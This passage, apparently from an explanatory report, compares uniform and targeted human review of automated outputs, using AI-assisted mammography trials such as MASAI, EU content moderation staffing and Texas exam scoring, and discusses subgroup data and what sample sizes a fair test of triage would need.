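In the AI group only, software changed how many radiologists read each scan and marked where they should look. A radiologist working alone with these marks might find more cancers than two radiologists without them, even if the scans for a second reading were chosen at random. The marks might also have compensated for a poor choice of scans.

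Other studies suggest that the marks alone can help. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a study in Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each scan. AI support raised cancer detection by 13.8%, from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000 women, without reallocating readers. But radiologists who usually work alone may benefit more or less from AI than Swedish radiologists, so subtracting this increase from the MASAI result would not give the effect of triage.

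In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists did not see the AI's results. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software acted as an independent third reader, and scans above a set risk score went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged them. This keeps the AI's marks from influencing the radiologists' readings, but it adds a reader instead of helping to decide where to use the existing ones.

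A trial with four groups could separate the effect of reallocating readers from the effect of showing them the AI's marks. Two groups would use double reading and two would use triage, and radiologists would see the marks in only one group of each pair. Comparing the two groups without marks would show the effect of reallocation.

The MASAI result also concerns only second readings, since every scan still had at least one human reader. Many AI services release their most confident outputs without any review, and the trial gives no direct evidence that this would be safe.

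### Subgroups in the screening trial

The researchers planned to compare sensitivity by age, breast density and cancer type, according to The ASCO Post. Density matters because dense tissue can hide a tumour on a scan. The medical reference service epocrates reports that the results were consistent across age groups and density levels.

Consistent results across subgroups do not rule out moderate differences, because each subgroup contains few interval cancers. If the 82 interval cancers with AI and the 93 without were spread evenly over four levels of density, each level would have about 20 with AI and 23 without. Even if one level had 30 with AI and 23 without, chance could easily explain the difference.

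The subgroups listed for the trial do not include ethnicity, so the published comparisons do not show whether the risk score sends cancers to a second reader equally often in every ethnic group. A health service with a different population would need to check this itself before relying on the Swedish result.

### Content moderation

The evidence from content moderation is mostly about staffing. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish the number of human moderators for each official EU language and indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is in each. These figures can show that a language has no moderators, but comparing languages that do have moderators requires more information.

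Staff numbers mean little without the number of posts. A platform with 100 moderators for 50 million German posts a month and 10 for 2 million Slovak posts would have more moderators per post in Slovak. Platforms may also count a moderator who works in several languages more than once. The estimates for hateful tweets in German and Spanish mentioned earlier were more informative because they combined staffing with the amount of hateful content.

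An automated error rate can also be misleading if it covers only the posts that a platform removes. Like any check limited to flagged outputs, it leaves out the harmful posts that the software missed. The rate could be 5% in both Slovak and German even if the software missed ten times as many harmful posts in Slovak.

If the platform counts an error only when a user successfully appeals, the measured error rate also depends on who appeals. Moderation would seem accurate for a language group that rarely appeals, just as marking would seem accurate in a Texas district that never requests a rescore.

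Even complete error rates would not be enough to measure the effect of triage. If errors fell after a platform adopted a new queue, the cause could also be a change in its software, rules or staffing, or in the amount of harmful content, which varies with events such as elections. Randomly assigning similar posts to the old and new queues would remove this problem.

### Uniform and targeted review at the same budget

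None of the three services provides a full test of uniform against targeted review at an equal budget.

| Service | Who or what gets more review | Available comparison | Results by subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas exams | Low-confidence and unusual answers | Random and selected answers in the same exams | Agreement with human scores, random sample only |
| MASAI trial | High-risk scans | Randomised, against two readers for every scan | Sensitivity by age, density and cancer type |
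| Moderation under EU rules | Depends on the platform | No controlled comparison | Staff and accuracy indicators by language |

MASAI has the strongest design, because random assignment makes the two groups of women similar in everything except how radiologists read their scans. But the group with double reading used about 1.8 times as much reading time. To test the choice of which scans get a second reader at an equal budget, a trial would need a comparison group with the same AI marks and the same number of second readings, but with the women who get them chosen at random.

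Texas comes closer to comparing random and low-confidence review at equal budgets, since the agency reports results for both. Human scorers changed about 129 of every 1,000 short-answer scores they reviewed in the random sample, and about 275 of every 1,000 in the low-confidence group. These rates don't show how accurate the final scores would be if the agency used only one kind of review.

Texas also has far more data on subgroups than MASAI. Disagreements between the engine and human scorers are common, and the random sample contains hundreds of thousands of answers from several groups. Missed cancers are rare, so even a trial of more than 100,000 women includes too few of them to compare small groups.

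An operator could run the missing test by randomly assigning similar batches to uniform or targeted review, with the same number of reviews in each, and then having people check a fresh random sample of finished outputs from every subgroup. In the running example, B's error rate after review is 22.8% under uniform review and 2.5% when reviewers check all of B. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require checking about 40 finished outputs from B under each rule. Triage that mostly selects outputs from A leaves B's rate at 21.0%, and the same chance of distinguishing this from uniform review would require about 8,300 outputs from B under each rule.
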